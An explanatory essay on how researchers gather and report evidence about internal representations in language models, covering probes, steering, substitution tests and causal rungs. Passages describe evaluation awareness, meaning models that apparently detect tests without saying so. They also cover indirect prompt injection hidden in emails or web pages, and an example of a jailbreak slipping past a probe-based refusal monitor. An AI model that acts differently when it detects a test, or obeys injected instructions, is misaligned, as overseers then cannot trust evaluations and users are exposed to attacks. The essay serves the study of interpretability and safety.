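# Evidence About Internal Representations in Language Models: Its Kinds, What Each Supports and How to Report It

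## What happens inside a language model and what it means to say that it represents something

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes what text is likely to come next. Between the input and the result, the network calculates many intermediate numbers. An internal representation is a pattern in those numbers that stands for something, such as a city, a grammatical role or the possibility that the current conversation is a test. Nobody puts these patterns there by hand. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) notes that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces, so anyone who wants to know what a model represents has to collect evidence.

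Researchers study what a language model represents in several ways. Some train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a property of the text from the numbers the model computes between its input and output. Others build tools that turn these numbers into sentences, or study reasoning that the model carries out in the numbers without writing it down. Others replace some of the numbers and measure how the output changes. Researchers can also ask the model directly, since it can answer in text.

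### From text to the next token

Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracer*, a public web tool, shows the tokens for the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is" in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google DeepMind. There are eleven: a marker for the start of the text, "Fact", the colon, and one token for each of the eight remaining words.

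The model turns each token into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers (2,304 in Gemma 2 2B), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers (26 in that model). Each layer produces a new vector, called an activation, at each token position. An activation's site is its layer and token position. The activations that a model carries from one layer or step to the next make up its hidden state. The Dallas prompt has 11 tokens, which gives 11 × 26 = 286 sites in Gemma 2 2B, so the claim that "the model represents Texas" is incomplete without the site or sites.

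A layer does not throw away the list it receives. It computes an update and adds it on. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream, and they speak of layers "reading from" it and "writing to" it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give the arithmetic. Leaving out a rescaling step, the activations h after layer ℓ are

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

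and therefore, counting back to the vectors h(0) that the model started from,

h(ℓ) = h(0) + the sum of attention(k) + MLP(k) over all layers k from 1 to ℓ.

The attention part moves information between token positions. For each position, it assigns weights to that position and the earlier ones, then adds a weighted mixture of what it extracts from them. At the token "is", for instance, it might give most of the weight to "Dallas" and "capital". The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) part works on one position at a time, and Barez and colleagues associate it with transforming information and retrieving facts.

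Because the activation at a given site is a sum, a researcher can work out how much each component contributed to it. However, this also means that something layer 3 adds can stay in the sum until the end without any later layer using it.

After the last layer, the model converts the activation at the final position into one score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. It raises *e* to each score and divides each result by their sum. If there were only three candidates, with scores of 6 for "Austin", 3 for "Houston" and 2 for "Texas", their probabilities would be 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. A program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the computation again on the longer input.

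This loop lets a model store intermediate results in the text it writes. Many current models write a chain of thought, reasoning text that comes before the answer, such as "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin". Once the model has written "Texas", the word is part of the input for every later token. A model that answers "Austin" at once has no such text, so any step through Texas must happen in the activations, during a single pass through the layers. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), an announcement from the developer of the Claude models, makes the same distinction between text that a model writes to itself and activity that "operates silently" in its activations.

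### Directions

A model rarely represents a concept such as Texas in the simplest way, with just one of the 2,304 numbers. A single neuron, meaning one entry in such a list, often responds to several unrelated concepts. One proposed explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that models encode many more features than they have dimensions, so features must share neurons.

Researchers therefore look for directions, which are particular combinations of all the numbers. Suppose an activation had three numbers instead of 2,304, and that the Texas direction were (0.6, 0, 0.8) and the activation (2, −1, 3). Multiplying entry by entry and adding the results gives 1.2 + 0 + 2.4 = 3.6, which measures how strongly Texas is present in the activation. Subtracting 3.6 times the direction removes Texas and leaves (−0.16, −1, 0.12), for which the same measurement gives zero.

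The idea that concepts correspond to directions in this way is called the linear representation hypothesis. It has decent support, since simple probes work on many models and concepts, and adding a direction to the activations often shifts behaviour as intended. Some exceptions are well documented, including features that spread over several interacting subspaces. Barez and colleagues regard the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. They caution that even where it holds, a direction found to steer a model towards or away from refusing requests may not be the only place, or the only form, in which the model encodes refusal.

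### Austin, with or without Texas

A language model could reach the same immediate answer, "Austin", to the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" in two different ways. It may go from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, with a hidden state that represents Texas in between. Or its training data may have contained so many similar sentences that "Dallas" and "capital" together lead directly to "Austin".

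Sharkey and colleagues warn against inferring how a model does a task from how a person would do it. In one of their examples, a small transformer learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. A person might use simple carries, but the network had learned a method built on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave the Dallas question as a sentence to complete to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model. They concluded that the model uses the two-step route through Texas and a shortcut at the same time, so reliance on Texas can evidently be partial. When they replaced the model's internal features for Texas with those for California, it produced "Sacramento". Their result covers one prompt in one model, and another model might use only the shortcut. They also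 estimated that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose to publish successes.

### What "represents" asks for

In machine learning the word "representation" is cheap. People use it for almost any intermediate quantity between a network's input and its output. The philosopher Cameron Yetman wants something stricter, and Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, sets four conditions that are together enough for a system's internal state to represent a feature of the world or of its input:

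- the internal state carries information about the feature;
- the system can exploit that information;
- exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in circumstances;
- the internal state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

Information here means mutual information, I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) is the uncertainty about X and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. If half the prompts in a set are about cities in Texas and half are about cities in California, the uncertainty about which state a randomly chosen prompt concerns is one bit before anyone looks at the activation. The activation carries one bit of information if it identifies the state with certainty, and none if it leaves the odds even. Any value above zero meets Yetman's first condition.

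That standard is easy to meet, because nearly everything correlates with something. Yetman gives the example of a map of Toronto, which carries information about both the city's streets and the ink available at the factory that printed it. A traveller uses only the information about the streets, so the map represents the streets but not the ink.

Other philosophers set slightly different conditions. Harding (2023) requires that activations carry information about a property, that the model use this information, and that the activations could, in principle, misrepresent the property. For example, a hidden state that stood for Texas on a prompt about Oakland, and led the model to answer "Austin", would be a misrepresentation. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) addresses the more demanding question of whether a model has beliefs. It requires accuracy, use, coherence and uniformity,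 and considers Harding's misrepresentation condition redundant for that question. On all these accounts, carrying information is not enough for representation.

### Five claims about one hidden state

If a researcher says that the hidden state at a particular site in the Dallas run stands for Texas, the claim could mean any of five things.

1. *The information is present.* Some stated reader, such as a probe, can recover "Texas" from the activation. Texas is decodable at this site.
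2. *A tool can put it into words.* A verbalizer, which is a model that takes an activation as input and writes a description of it, produces text that mentions Texas.
3. *Replacing it changes the answer.* Researchers put in the corresponding hidden state from a prompt about Oakland, and the model answers "Sacramento".
4. *The model relied on it in the ordinary run.* With nobody editing anything, the answer "Austin" depended on what this hidden state contained. This is causal use.
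5. *The model can truthfully report it.* When a user asks, the model writes that it had Texas in play, and it writes this because the hidden state was there.

Yetman's conditions are relevant to the first, third and fourth of these. They do not require that a tool can describe the hidden state or that the model can report it, and Yetman says that a system need not have introspective access to its own representations. So a model could represent Texas in the full philosophical sense even if every verbalizer missed it and the model's own account left it out.

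An invented model illustrates the opposite case, in which the information is present but no other condition is met. Its hidden state at the token "Dallas" consists of three numbers. The first is a code for the city, 17 for Dallas and 18 for Oakland. The second is +1 for cities in Texas and −1 for cities in California, which the model learned in training because it helps with another task, such as naming local newspapers. The third is irrelevant here. When the question is about capitals, later layers use only the first number and retrieve a memorised entry that pairs 17 with Austin.

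A probe on the second number identifies Texas every time, but the verbalizer for this model writes "a large American city, in a question about capitals" and never mentions Texas. Changing the second number from +1 to −1 leaves the answer at "Austin", because no later layer uses that number for questions about capitals. The model therefore did not rely on it in the ordinary run either. If a user then asks how the model got its answer, the model writes that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas. The geography is correct, but the explanation is a false account of the computation, and the model would write the same sentence with the second number set to −1.

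The case also shows how much depends on wording. Anyone who knows some geography can also infer Texas from the city code, or from the word "Dallas" in the prompt. Saying that "the information is present" therefore means little without specifying who or what is reading it. And if the researchers had replaced all three numbers with the ones from the Oakland run, the answer would have changed to "Sacramento", even though the model never uses Texas or California as an intermediate step. A changed answer is informative only if the report states exactly what the researchers replaced.

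### Where the difference matters

Developers now use readings of hidden states in safety audits of the models they release. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic used the paper's verbalizers in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, and that they turned up cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not write this. For the later Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic scored such readings on a scale from 1 to 10, quoted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). Scores of 2 to 5 mean that the evidence is weak, or that the internal state is present but unconnected to anything the model does. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect the state to a concrete choice. For awareness of being in a test, 43% of the audit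 transcripts scored 6 or more, against 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. Read literally, a score of 6 or more is a claim that the model relied on this awareness when it made a choice. That is worrying because a model that behaves well when it detects a test may behave differently elsewhere. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

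News coverage tends to use the word "thoughts" for all five claims. In July 2026, Anthropic announced research on a set of internal patterns, each linked to a word, and said that when a pattern is active, the model has that word "on its mind". Four days later, the technology site Tom's Hardware ran the headline *Anthropic says it can read Claude's 'thoughts'* (Martindale, 2026). In Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026), the "thoughts" are patterns that researchers injected into models to map their capacity for introspection. The first headline is about researchers reading a model's activations, which would not establish that the model can report on them itself, the subject of the second. Bergmann (2026), in *What Anthropic's J-space research means for the future of AI*, written for IBM, observes that admirers and critics of the July research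 alike often took Anthropic to be calling its models conscious, when the company had drawn an analogy between some of their internal patterns and one prominent model of conscious thought.

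## Sorting the evidence by the claim it can support

It is safer to sort evidence by claim level, meaning the strongest statement a result supports, than by method, because the method alone does not determine which of the five claims about Texas a researcher can make. For example, training a probe only observes the model, but a researcher can also use the probe's direction to edit the model's activations, and the result of that edit supports a different claim from the probe's accuracy.

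### Association, intervention and counterfactual

The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranges questions about causes on a ladder with three rungs. The first, association, is about whether A goes along with B. The second, intervention, is about whether changing A changes B. The third, counterfactuals, is about whether B would have been different in a particular past case if A had been different. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply this ladder to research on the internals of language models. Their rule is that evidence from one rung does not support a claim on the rung above, and their running example is a model that refuses some requests.

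In an invented model, the hidden state at one site consists of two numbers. The first is +1 if the request concerns a dangerous subject and −1 if it does not. Later layers ignore the first number and produce a refusal if and only if the second is positive. On the researchers' prompts, the model refuses every dangerous request and grants every harmless one, so the hidden state is always (1, 1) or (−1, −1).

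**Association.** The researchers record the hidden state h and the outcome y (1 for a refusal, 0 for compliance) for each prompt, then test whether knowing h changes the probability of a refusal, that is, whether p(y | h) differs from p(y). It does here, because either number predicts the outcome perfectly. Joshi and colleagues accept the conclusion that refusal is decodable from this layer, but not that the model represents refusal there or that the layer computes it. A probe can predict every outcome from the first number alone, even though that number has no effect on what the model does.

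**Intervention.** The researchers now overwrite the hidden state with a value h̃ they choose and let the rest of the computation run. Pearl writes this as do(h := h̃) to distinguish setting a value from observing it. The researchers compare p(y | do(h := h̃)) with the ordinary refusal rate. Setting the second number in the hidden state to +1 on harmless prompts makes the model refuse them all, while changing the first number has no effect. This supports the claim that intervening here changes refusal under the conditions tested. It does not show that the researchers have found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals.

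**Counterfactual.** A claim on this rung, the highest, is harder to establish than one on the rungs below, but it is not broader. Suppose a jailbreak succeeds and the model complies with a dangerous request, with hidden state (1, −1). In the invented model, changing the −1 to +1 would have made it refuse this request. Joshi and colleagues allow that claim for this pass through the layers, but nothing follows about other prompts.

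The third rung's requirements for a neural network are less clear. In medicine, doctors cannot both give a patient a drug and withhold it at the same moment, so a counterfactual claim rests on assumptions about everything they did not observe. Joshi and colleagues ask researchers studying neural networks to follow the same procedure, which is to infer the background factors behind the observed run, make the change, and then compute the result with those factors held fixed. Ordinary activation patching, they say, performs only the middle step. But researchers can run a language model again on the same prompt with the same weights, and they can observe everything in the run apart from the random choice of tokens. If they replace one whole activation in the repeat run, they get the counterfactual output for that activation directly. Claims about a concept are still difficult, because "if the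 model had not represented Texas" does not specify which numbers should change and which should stay the same. Joshi and colleagues say it is an open question when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide in transformers.

### What a result leaves undecided

Evidence from the right rung can still fail to answer a question. Joshi and colleagues use three terms from statistics to explain why. An estimand is the exact quantity that would answer the question. For a probe, it is how well refusal can be predicted from h, and for an edit, how much the edit changes the refusal rate. An equivalence class is a set of hypotheses that the available evidence cannot distinguish. An estimand is identifiable, up to such a class, if it has the same value for every hypothesis within the class and different values for different classes. Measuring it then shows which class contains the correct hypothesis,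 but not which hypothesis it is.

In the invented model, one hypothesis is that the first number drives refusals, and another is that the second does. Both fit every recorded prompt, so they are in the same equivalence class under observation. But they imply different results if someone edits the second number, so the effect of that edit is not identifiable from observation. A single intervention is enough to tell the hypotheses apart. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same, so telling them apart takes a magnet.

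Intervention results can also fit more than one explanation. If patching one component changes the behaviour, patching another might do the same. Researchers often propose a circuit, a subset of components that they think is responsible for a behaviour, and test it by replacing the signals from everything outside it. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, show that such a test can give a higher score to a circuit that reproduces the model's behaviour less well than another of equal size. This can happen because the replacement changes the conditions in which the remaining components operate.

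Published claims often go beyond their evidence, at least on a literal reading. In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues rated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, comparing the rung of the method with the rung of the wording. Of the 185 claims they could score, 53.5% were worded on a higher rung than their evidence, and 12.4% were two rungs above it. Typically, papers reported probe results as what a model "encodes" and patching results as "the circuit". Language models did the rating, with some human checking, and they agreed only moderately about the wording (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The rules also placed "encodes" on the top rung, although many researchers use it to mean "is decodable from". When the team reclassified the 12 claims whose gap came only from such conventions, the share worded above the evidence fell to 47%. They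 present the result as a finding about vocabulary, not about whether the research is reliable, but it does show that readers cannot infer the strength of the evidence from the verb.

### Families of evidence and status labels

Mechanistic Validity, an online framework for judging claims about circuits, sorts evidence by the kind of signal a method produces. Its page *Evidence Families* distinguishes six:

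- causal: how behaviour changes after an edit;
- structural: what the weights show without running the model;
- representational: what information the activations carry, and in what geometric form;
- behavioural: what the model or a proposed circuit outputs under controlled conditions;
- information-theoretic: how strongly internal states and other variables depend on one another, in bits;
- measurement-theoretic: how far the other measurements can be trusted.

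Unlike Pearl's rungs, these families are not ranked. The framework gives most weight to agreement between families that fail for different reasons. For example, if researchers ablate a component (remove its contribution) and a backup takes over, the behaviour barely changes and the component can wrongly appear unimportant. A second causal method may lead to the same error. An analysis of the weights avoids this error because it involves no run in which a backup could take over. It may instead describe a structure that the model never uses, but an intervention can test whether the model uses it.

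The ladder limits what a result can support, and the families help readers judge whether a second result adds much to the first. Ten probes that agree make it more credible that a property is decodable, but they don't show what happens when someone edits the activation.

Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts* then gives each claim a status label:

- **Proposed:** someone has stated a testable claim and measured something, but has not tested it causally. A probe result without an intervention stays here, however accurate the probe.
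- **Causally suggestive:** disrupting the component changes the behaviour by more than disrupting a random set of the same size.
- **Mechanistically supported:** the component is also enough to reproduce the behaviour, and the effect is specific and consistent.
- **Triangulated:** methods with different assumptions agree, and the result holds beyond the prompts that produced it.
- **Validated:** the account is complete within a stated scope. The framework's examples come from toy models, including one trained on modular addition.

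Two labels lie outside this progression. A claim is Underdetermined if several explanations fit the evidence about equally well, and Disconfirmed if the evidence contradicts it. The label depends on the weakest kind of support, so a strong intervention result cannot make up for an unreliable measurement.

The framework and Joshi and colleagues define "necessary" differently. In the framework, a component is necessary if disrupting it harms the behaviour more than the random comparison does, usually averaged over many prompts. For Joshi and colleagues, necessity is a claim on the third rung, that the output for a particular input would have been different without the component. A component can meet the first definition but fail the second on any prompt where a backup takes over, so researchers who call a component necessary should say whether they mean on average or in a single run.

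### Vehicle and content

Both schemes assume that researchers know what they are looking for, such as refusal or Texas. Philosophers distinguish the vehicle, which is the physical state (such as the activation at one site in the Dallas run), from the content, which is what that state stands for (such as Texas). Yetman notes a complaint that machine-learning researchers use "feature" for both. Editing a feature changes a vehicle, but showing what the vehicle's content was requires a further argument.

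One set of activations can carry several kinds of information. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, imagines BERT, an older Google model, filling the blank in "The man with the children ___ at us". Its activations might carry information about which nouns are singular and about the sentence's grammatical structure. Suppose that researchers degrade the information about which nouns are singular, and BERT no longer gives "waves" a higher probability than "wave". If their edit also scrambled the information about grammatical structure, they would be wrong to attribute the change to the loss of singular and plural information.

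Correlation cannot establish what an internal state represents. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) give the example of cells in the visual cortex that respond to a bright patch beside a dark one. If carrying information were enough for representation, such a cell would represent an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects and a bit of texture, all at once. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) discusses a related puzzle about error, known as Fodor's disjunction problem. Suppose a hidden state usually occurs for cities in Texas but occasionally for cities in Oklahoma. It might represent Texas and sometimes be wrong, or represent "Texas or Oklahoma" and always be right.

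A common way to decide what the state represents is to look at how the rest of the system uses it. If later layers respond to it by retrieving "Austin", that favours reading it as Texas and treating the Oklahoma cases as errors. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) similarly ties a state's content to its causal role, which includes both what produces the state and what it affects.

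Harding turns the usual philosophical criteria into experiments. For *information*, a probe must predict the property on inputs it has not seen. For *use*, researchers make an edit that reduces the information any plausible probe can extract about the property and leaves other properties roughly unchanged. The output should then get worse in the expected way. If a model gave "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%, losing the information about grammatical number should bring both close to 50%. A shift to 99% for "was" and 1% for "were" would not be the expected change, since the model would still be choosing the singular.

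To test for *misrepresentation*, researchers examine an error. Suppose BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and researchers suspect that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. They edit the hidden state towards "noun" without changing anything else. If the model then rates the sentence as more acceptable, this supports their suspicion. In practice nobody can try every probe or hold every other property fixed, and Harding presents these experiments as ideals that real ones approximate. She also calls the criteria building blocks for a theory of representation rather than strict necessary and sufficient conditions.

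Yetman accepts versions of the first two criteria but rejects the third, seeing no reason to build misrepresentation into the definition when accuracy and success do not always go together. A map of Toronto that gets only the highways right still works for a driver who stays on them, while an accurate map misleads someone who lines it up with the compass the wrong way round. This disagreement matters little for most experiments, because both philosophers require information and use, and therefore evidence from at least the first two rungs. Harding's third experiment is still worth running, since it tests a risky prediction about which errors an edit should repair.

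### Six kinds of evidence

The table applies these distinctions to the main ways of studying what a model represents. Each method supports the claim listed for it only if the experiment went well and had suitable controls.

| Evidence | What researchers do | What they measure | Claim it supports | Typical overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probes | Train a small classifier on activations from one site | Accuracy on new examples, compared with a control | The property is decodable here by this kind of probe | "The model encodes this and uses it" |
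| Readouts into words | Give an activation to a verbalizer or another tool that produces words | How well the words match known facts or help to reconstruct the activation | This tool recovers this description from the activation | "This is what the model was thinking" |
| Studies of latent reasoning | Track or disturb hidden states while the model works without writing out its steps | Whether intermediate results appear, and whether disturbing them changes the answer | Intermediate results are decodable at these sites; with edits, changing them affects the answer | "The model reasons in these steps" |
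| Substitution tests | Replace a hidden state, or part of one, with a state from a donor | The change in output, compared with control edits | Replacing this state changes the output under the tested conditions | "This is the mechanism" |
| Stated reasons | Read the model's chain of thought or later explanation, and vary the factors in the prompt | Whether the answer depends on a factor and whether the text mentions it | The model gave this reason; with changed prompts, the factor affects the answer | "This is how the model reached its answer" |
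| Introspective reports | Ask the model about its internal state, ideally after planting a known one | How often the report is right, including when there is nothing to report | The model can report this kind of state under these conditions | "The model knows its own thoughts" |

Adding an experiment can support a higher-level claim. Reading a chain of thought is observation, but changing a fact in the prompt is an intervention, which Joshi and colleagues place on the second rung. If the answer changes, the fact affected it. That still does not show which hidden states carried that effect, or that the model's explanation came from the same process as the answer. An introspective report also needs evidence linking the hidden state to the words that describe it. Neither the ladder nor the six families has a special category for a model's account of itself. The account is more output, and any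 claim about why the model wrote it needs its own evidence.

None of the six rows includes causal use, which concerns ordinary, unedited runs. A substitution test comes closest, but it shows what happens when researchers replace one internal state with another. The edit may also bring in other information or push the model into conditions it would not normally meet.

### Steering along a probe's direction

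Steering is a borderline case because its result comes from an intervention that uses a direction found by observation. Researchers train a probe, treat its weights as a direction and add a multiple of that direction to the activations.

In the invented refusal model, a probe that weighs both numbers equally has the direction (0.71, 0.71). Adding twice this direction to the hidden state of a harmless request, (−1, −1), gives (0.42, 0.42). The second number is now positive, so the model refuses. The steering works even though later layers do not use the first number, which represents dangerous subjects. For the successful jailbreak, whose hidden state is (1, −1), the probe's score is 0.71 − 0.71 = 0. This score does not indicate whether the model will refuse, although the model in fact complies. Someone who had trusted the steering result and used the probe to monitor refusals would have missed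 this jailbreak.

Joshi and colleagues therefore regard a steering direction as a way to control behaviour. Before anyone calls it a variable in the model's own computation, they want evidence that it works on other kinds of prompt, that its effects are specific and, ideally, that it combines as expected with other parts of the computation.

A stronger case is Othello-GPT, a small model that researchers trained on transcripts of the board game Othello without giving it the rules. As Yetman recounts, Nanda and colleagues trained a linear probe to classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty". They then added a direction to the activations at every layer to flip one piece from one player to the other, and the model's predicted moves changed to match the altered board. This is more informative than making a model more polite, because the rules of Othello determine exactly which moves should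 become legal, and a general disturbance would be unlikely to produce those moves. Yetman concludes that these states play the role of representations. At a minimum, the result supports the claim that editing the state changes the output in the way the state's label predicts.

In an ordinary game, whether the model relies on the board state depends on the stage of play. Nanda and colleagues also found that, as a game progresses, the model often computes its next move before it computes the board state. This is probably because almost every empty square is a legal move by then, so the model can find a legal move without using the board state. A probe may still read the position correctly at that stage, but this is not evidence that the model used the position to choose its move.

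## Probes: evidence that information is present

The probe that recovered Othello boards was linear, as are most probes in current use. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation and turns it into a probability.

### Training and testing a linear probe

Researchers start with texts whose labels they know, such as prompts about cities in Texas (y = 1) and cities in California (y = 0). They run the model on each prompt and record the activation h at one site. The model's own weights stay as they are. The probe has one weight for every number in the activation, together written w, and a constant b. Its score z and its predicted probability p are

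z = w · h + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The second formula is the logistic function, which converts any score into a number between 0 and 1. For the earlier activation (2, −1, 3), with weights (0.6, 0, 0.8) and b = −2, the weighted sum is 3.6, so z = 1.6 and p = 0.83. The probe's estimated probability that the prompt concerns Texas is therefore 83%.

Training adjusts w and b to improve these predictions, usually by reducing the cross-entropy loss, −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]. For p = 0.83, the loss is 0.18 if the prompt concerns Texas and 1.78 if it concerns California. After each example or small batch, the training program adds a small multiple of (y − p)h to the weights. A correct, fairly confident prediction therefore changes the weights little, while the same prediction about a Californian city moves them about five times as far in the opposite direction.

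Researchers then test the probe on texts that it was not trained on. If prompts about Dallas appear in both the training set and the test set, the probe can succeed by recognising Dallas. A better split puts all prompts about a given city in the same set.

*Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this method on eight open-weight models, the largest with 2.8 trillion parameters. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent will read during a task. The researchers recorded the activation just before each of the agent's turns and labelled it by whether the latest tool result contained an attack, regardless of whether the agent obeyed. They trained probes on eight combinations of task environment, attack and agent instructions, and tested them on sixteen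 in which all three were new.

Dong and colleagues measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. The best probe for each model reached between 0.934 and 0.979, while random directions averaged between 0.46 and 0.59. The top figures are slightly inflated because the best layer for each model was chosen using the same test set. *Persona Perspectives* (2026), which trains truth and morality probes on another eight models, also reuses test statements to choose a layer and warns that the accuracies do not independently validate the choice. Choosing the layer with a third set of examples, used only for that purpose, avoids the problem.

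Plain accuracy can mislead when one label is rare. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, studied an assistant that decides when to join a group conversation, which it should do at only about 13% of the points in their data. A probe that always predicted silence would be about 87% accurate without using the activation. Mendi and Bent also warn about textual leakage, in which the text already reveals the label. If a model has just written "so I should stay silent", a probe at the end of that passage may recover only the written conclusion.

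### Control tasks and selectivity

An activation with thousands of numbers gives a probe a lot of room to memorise. Hewitt and Liang proposed a way to measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). Researchers train the same kind of probe on the same activations, but with labels that they assigned at random. These random labels have no linguistic meaning, so whatever accuracy the probe reaches on them comes from its own capacity to learn arbitrary associations. Selectivity is the difference:

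selectivity = accuracy on the true labels − accuracy on the control labels

Suppose a probe predicts whether a word is a noun with 92% accuracy. For the control task, researchers toss a coin once for each word in the vocabulary, so "river" might always be labeled 1 and "quickly" always 0. If they tossed the coin again for every occurrence, there would be no pattern to learn, and even a powerful probe would score about 50% on new text. With consistent labels, the probe scores 85%, so its selectivity is 92 − 85 = 7 percentage points.

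A probe that reaches 85% on arbitrary control labels could have reached much of its 92% on the true labels by memorising which individual words are nouns. A different probe with 90% on the true labels and 58% on the control labels would be better evidence that the activations distinguish nouns systematically, despite its lower accuracy. But the 7-point gap between the first probe's scores does not measure how much of its accuracy comes from a systematic pattern, because the probe might use such a pattern for the true task and memorise only for the control task, where it has no alternative.

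Selectivity also does not show which systematic property the probe found. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* on probing gives the example of a probe for syntax tree depth that might succeed because the activations encode sentence length. Longer sentences tend to have deeper trees, and a control with shuffled labels would not distinguish the two properties. Researchers need examples that separate them, such as long sentences with shallow trees.

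Probing papers are now expected to include random controls, though *Case Study* finds that many still lack them. The form of control varies. Dong and colleagues, for example, used random directions, which test whether the activations separate the classes even along arbitrary directions, but not how much a trained probe can memorise.

### From decodable to used

Three other papers from the same period changed how researchers interpret a successful probe. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026), a study of whether models represent the options they reject, builds on all three.

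*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) treats a probe's performance as an estimate of information. If H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label and L is the probe's average loss on new examples, both in bits, then the activation carries at least H(Y) − L bits about the label. With two equally common labels and a loss of 0.4 bits, the activation carries at least 0.6 bits. A more powerful probe may raise this minimum by lowering the loss, so a probe's simplicity alone does not justify what researchers infer from it.

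On this view, a model's activations cannot contain information about the label that the prompt lacks, because the model computes them from the prompt. A probe can show that the information has become easy for a particular reader to extract. Good probing studies therefore include a baseline that uses only the text, and that baseline was decisive in Sion's study.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021) showed in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* that a probe can be highly accurate for a property that the model does not need for its task. The invented model with a spare number for Texas is an example. Their point is now mainly a rule about wording, that a probe's success justifies calling a property "decodable" but not "used".

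*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2021) introduced a way to test whether a model uses the information a probe detects. Researchers find the direction the probe relies on and subtract it from the activations, as in the earlier calculation that removed Texas. Because other directions may carry the same property, they train a new probe on what remains, subtract its direction too, and repeat until linear probes do no better than guessing. Then they let the model finish its computation. If its behaviour changes more than it does when they remove the same number of random directions, the model probably relied on something in the removed part. If its behaviour stays the same, the information the probe accurately detected made little difference to the output.

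Removing a direction can also damage correlated properties, and a linear procedure may leave the same information encoded nonlinearly. Despite these limits, many researchers now follow a probe with a removal like this one or with a substitution test.

### Truth probes and an assigned persona

A truth probe is a linear probe trained on true and false statements. It could serve as a lie detector if its direction tracked what a model represents as true and the model's answers depended on that representation. Researchers have rarely checked the second condition, but Aniket Ghosh tested it in November 2026.

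Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, asked models from four families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo) to take on the persona of a European scholar living in 1500. With the persona, the models accepted between 41% and 89% of the falsehoods that people believed in 1500, compared with 3% to 6% without it. The truth probes also rated these statements as more true with the persona. On their own, these results would suggest that the persona changes what the model internally treats as true and that this changes its answers.

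Ghosh then removed the truth directions, which undid only 0% to 13% of the persona's effect, so almost all of the effect reached the answer some other way. For a model whose acceptance of such falsehoods had risen from 5% to 65%, undoing 13% of that rise would lower acceptance only to about 57%.

One possible reason is that the probe was in the wrong place, so Ghosh also trained a truth probe at the position where the model produces its answer. Its readings correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, yet it accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect. A correlation that high would persuade many readers that the probe had found what drives the answer. The results were similar when the models wrote full sentences and when Ghosh used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that takes little compute, instead of a prompt.

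Ghosh is fairly confident of the effect in these model families but less sure of the mechanism. The experiments cover only linear probes, so the persona's judgement of each statement may also exist in a nonlinear form that removing the directions left intact. It is still reasonably safe to conclude that these directions are good indicators of the persona's answers but contributed little to them in these tests.

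*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reads beliefs from truth probes and reports that personas shift internal truth representations only partially, leaving the model in a state that is neither straightforwardly honest nor deceptive. According to *when role playing do models believe what they say*, a post on the same study, the main comparison is between two kinds of statement on the same topic, both false today, of which the persona should endorse only one. For a scholar in 1500, such a pair might be "the Sun circles the Earth" and "the Sun circles the Moon". Present-day truth therefore cannot explain a difference in the probe's readings. But if most of a persona's influence on the answer bypasses the truth direction, as in Ghosh's experiments, a partial shift in those readings does not establish that the model's belief has partly shifted.

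*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* also cites 2023 research in which edits along a truth direction made models more truthful. This does not contradict Ghosh, because a large edit along a direction may change an answer that barely depends on that direction in an ordinary run.

### The path a model does not take

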